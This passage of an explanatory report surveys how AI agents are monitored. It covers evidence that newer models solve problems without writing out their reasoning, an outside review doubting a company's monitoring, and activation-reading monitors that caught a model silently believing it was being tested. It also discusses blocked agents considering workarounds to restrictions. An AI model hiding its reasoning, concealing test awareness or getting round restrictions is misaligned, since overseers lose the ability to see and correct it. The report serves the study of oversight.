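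More recent evidence supports that warning. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) reported that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, says that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. He also cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol's. A monitor that would have caught the agents of July 2026 might therefore do worse with later models.

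Outsiders have trouble judging how well a company's monitoring works. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was probably low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards. Examples left out of the public version of Anthropic's report made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Their review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report, so it gives grounds for doubt but does not measure how often the monitoring fails.

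### Signals inside the model

If an agent does not write down what it is considering, a monitor might still detect it in the model's activations, the numbers its neural network computes as it processes text. People can't read these numbers directly, but *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a way to translate them into words.

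The method uses two language models. The first receives a set of activations and writes a description of them, and the second tries to reconstruct the activations from that description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction, so the description has to contain information about what was happening inside the model that produced the activations. But training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true or easy to understand, so a description could be useful for reconstruction and still mislead a reader.

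Anthropic used the method to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before its release and found cases in which Claude believed it was being tested but did not say so. The researchers supported these findings with other methods. A similar tool might show that a blocked agent believes a restriction is part of a puzzle, or that it is considering a way around it. That would help distinguish between some rival explanations for a workaround, and might give a warning before the first forbidden action.

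Lindsey says Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, has shifted towards safety work that could produce useful results within 6 to 18 months. Anthropic already runs monitors that work by translating a model's activations into text, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a main defence. These monitors also have the same base-rate problem as monitors that read logs, because an agent may consider a workaround far more often than it tries one. A business that uses a model over the internet normally can't see the model's activations, so it has to rely on its own logs or the developer's alerts.
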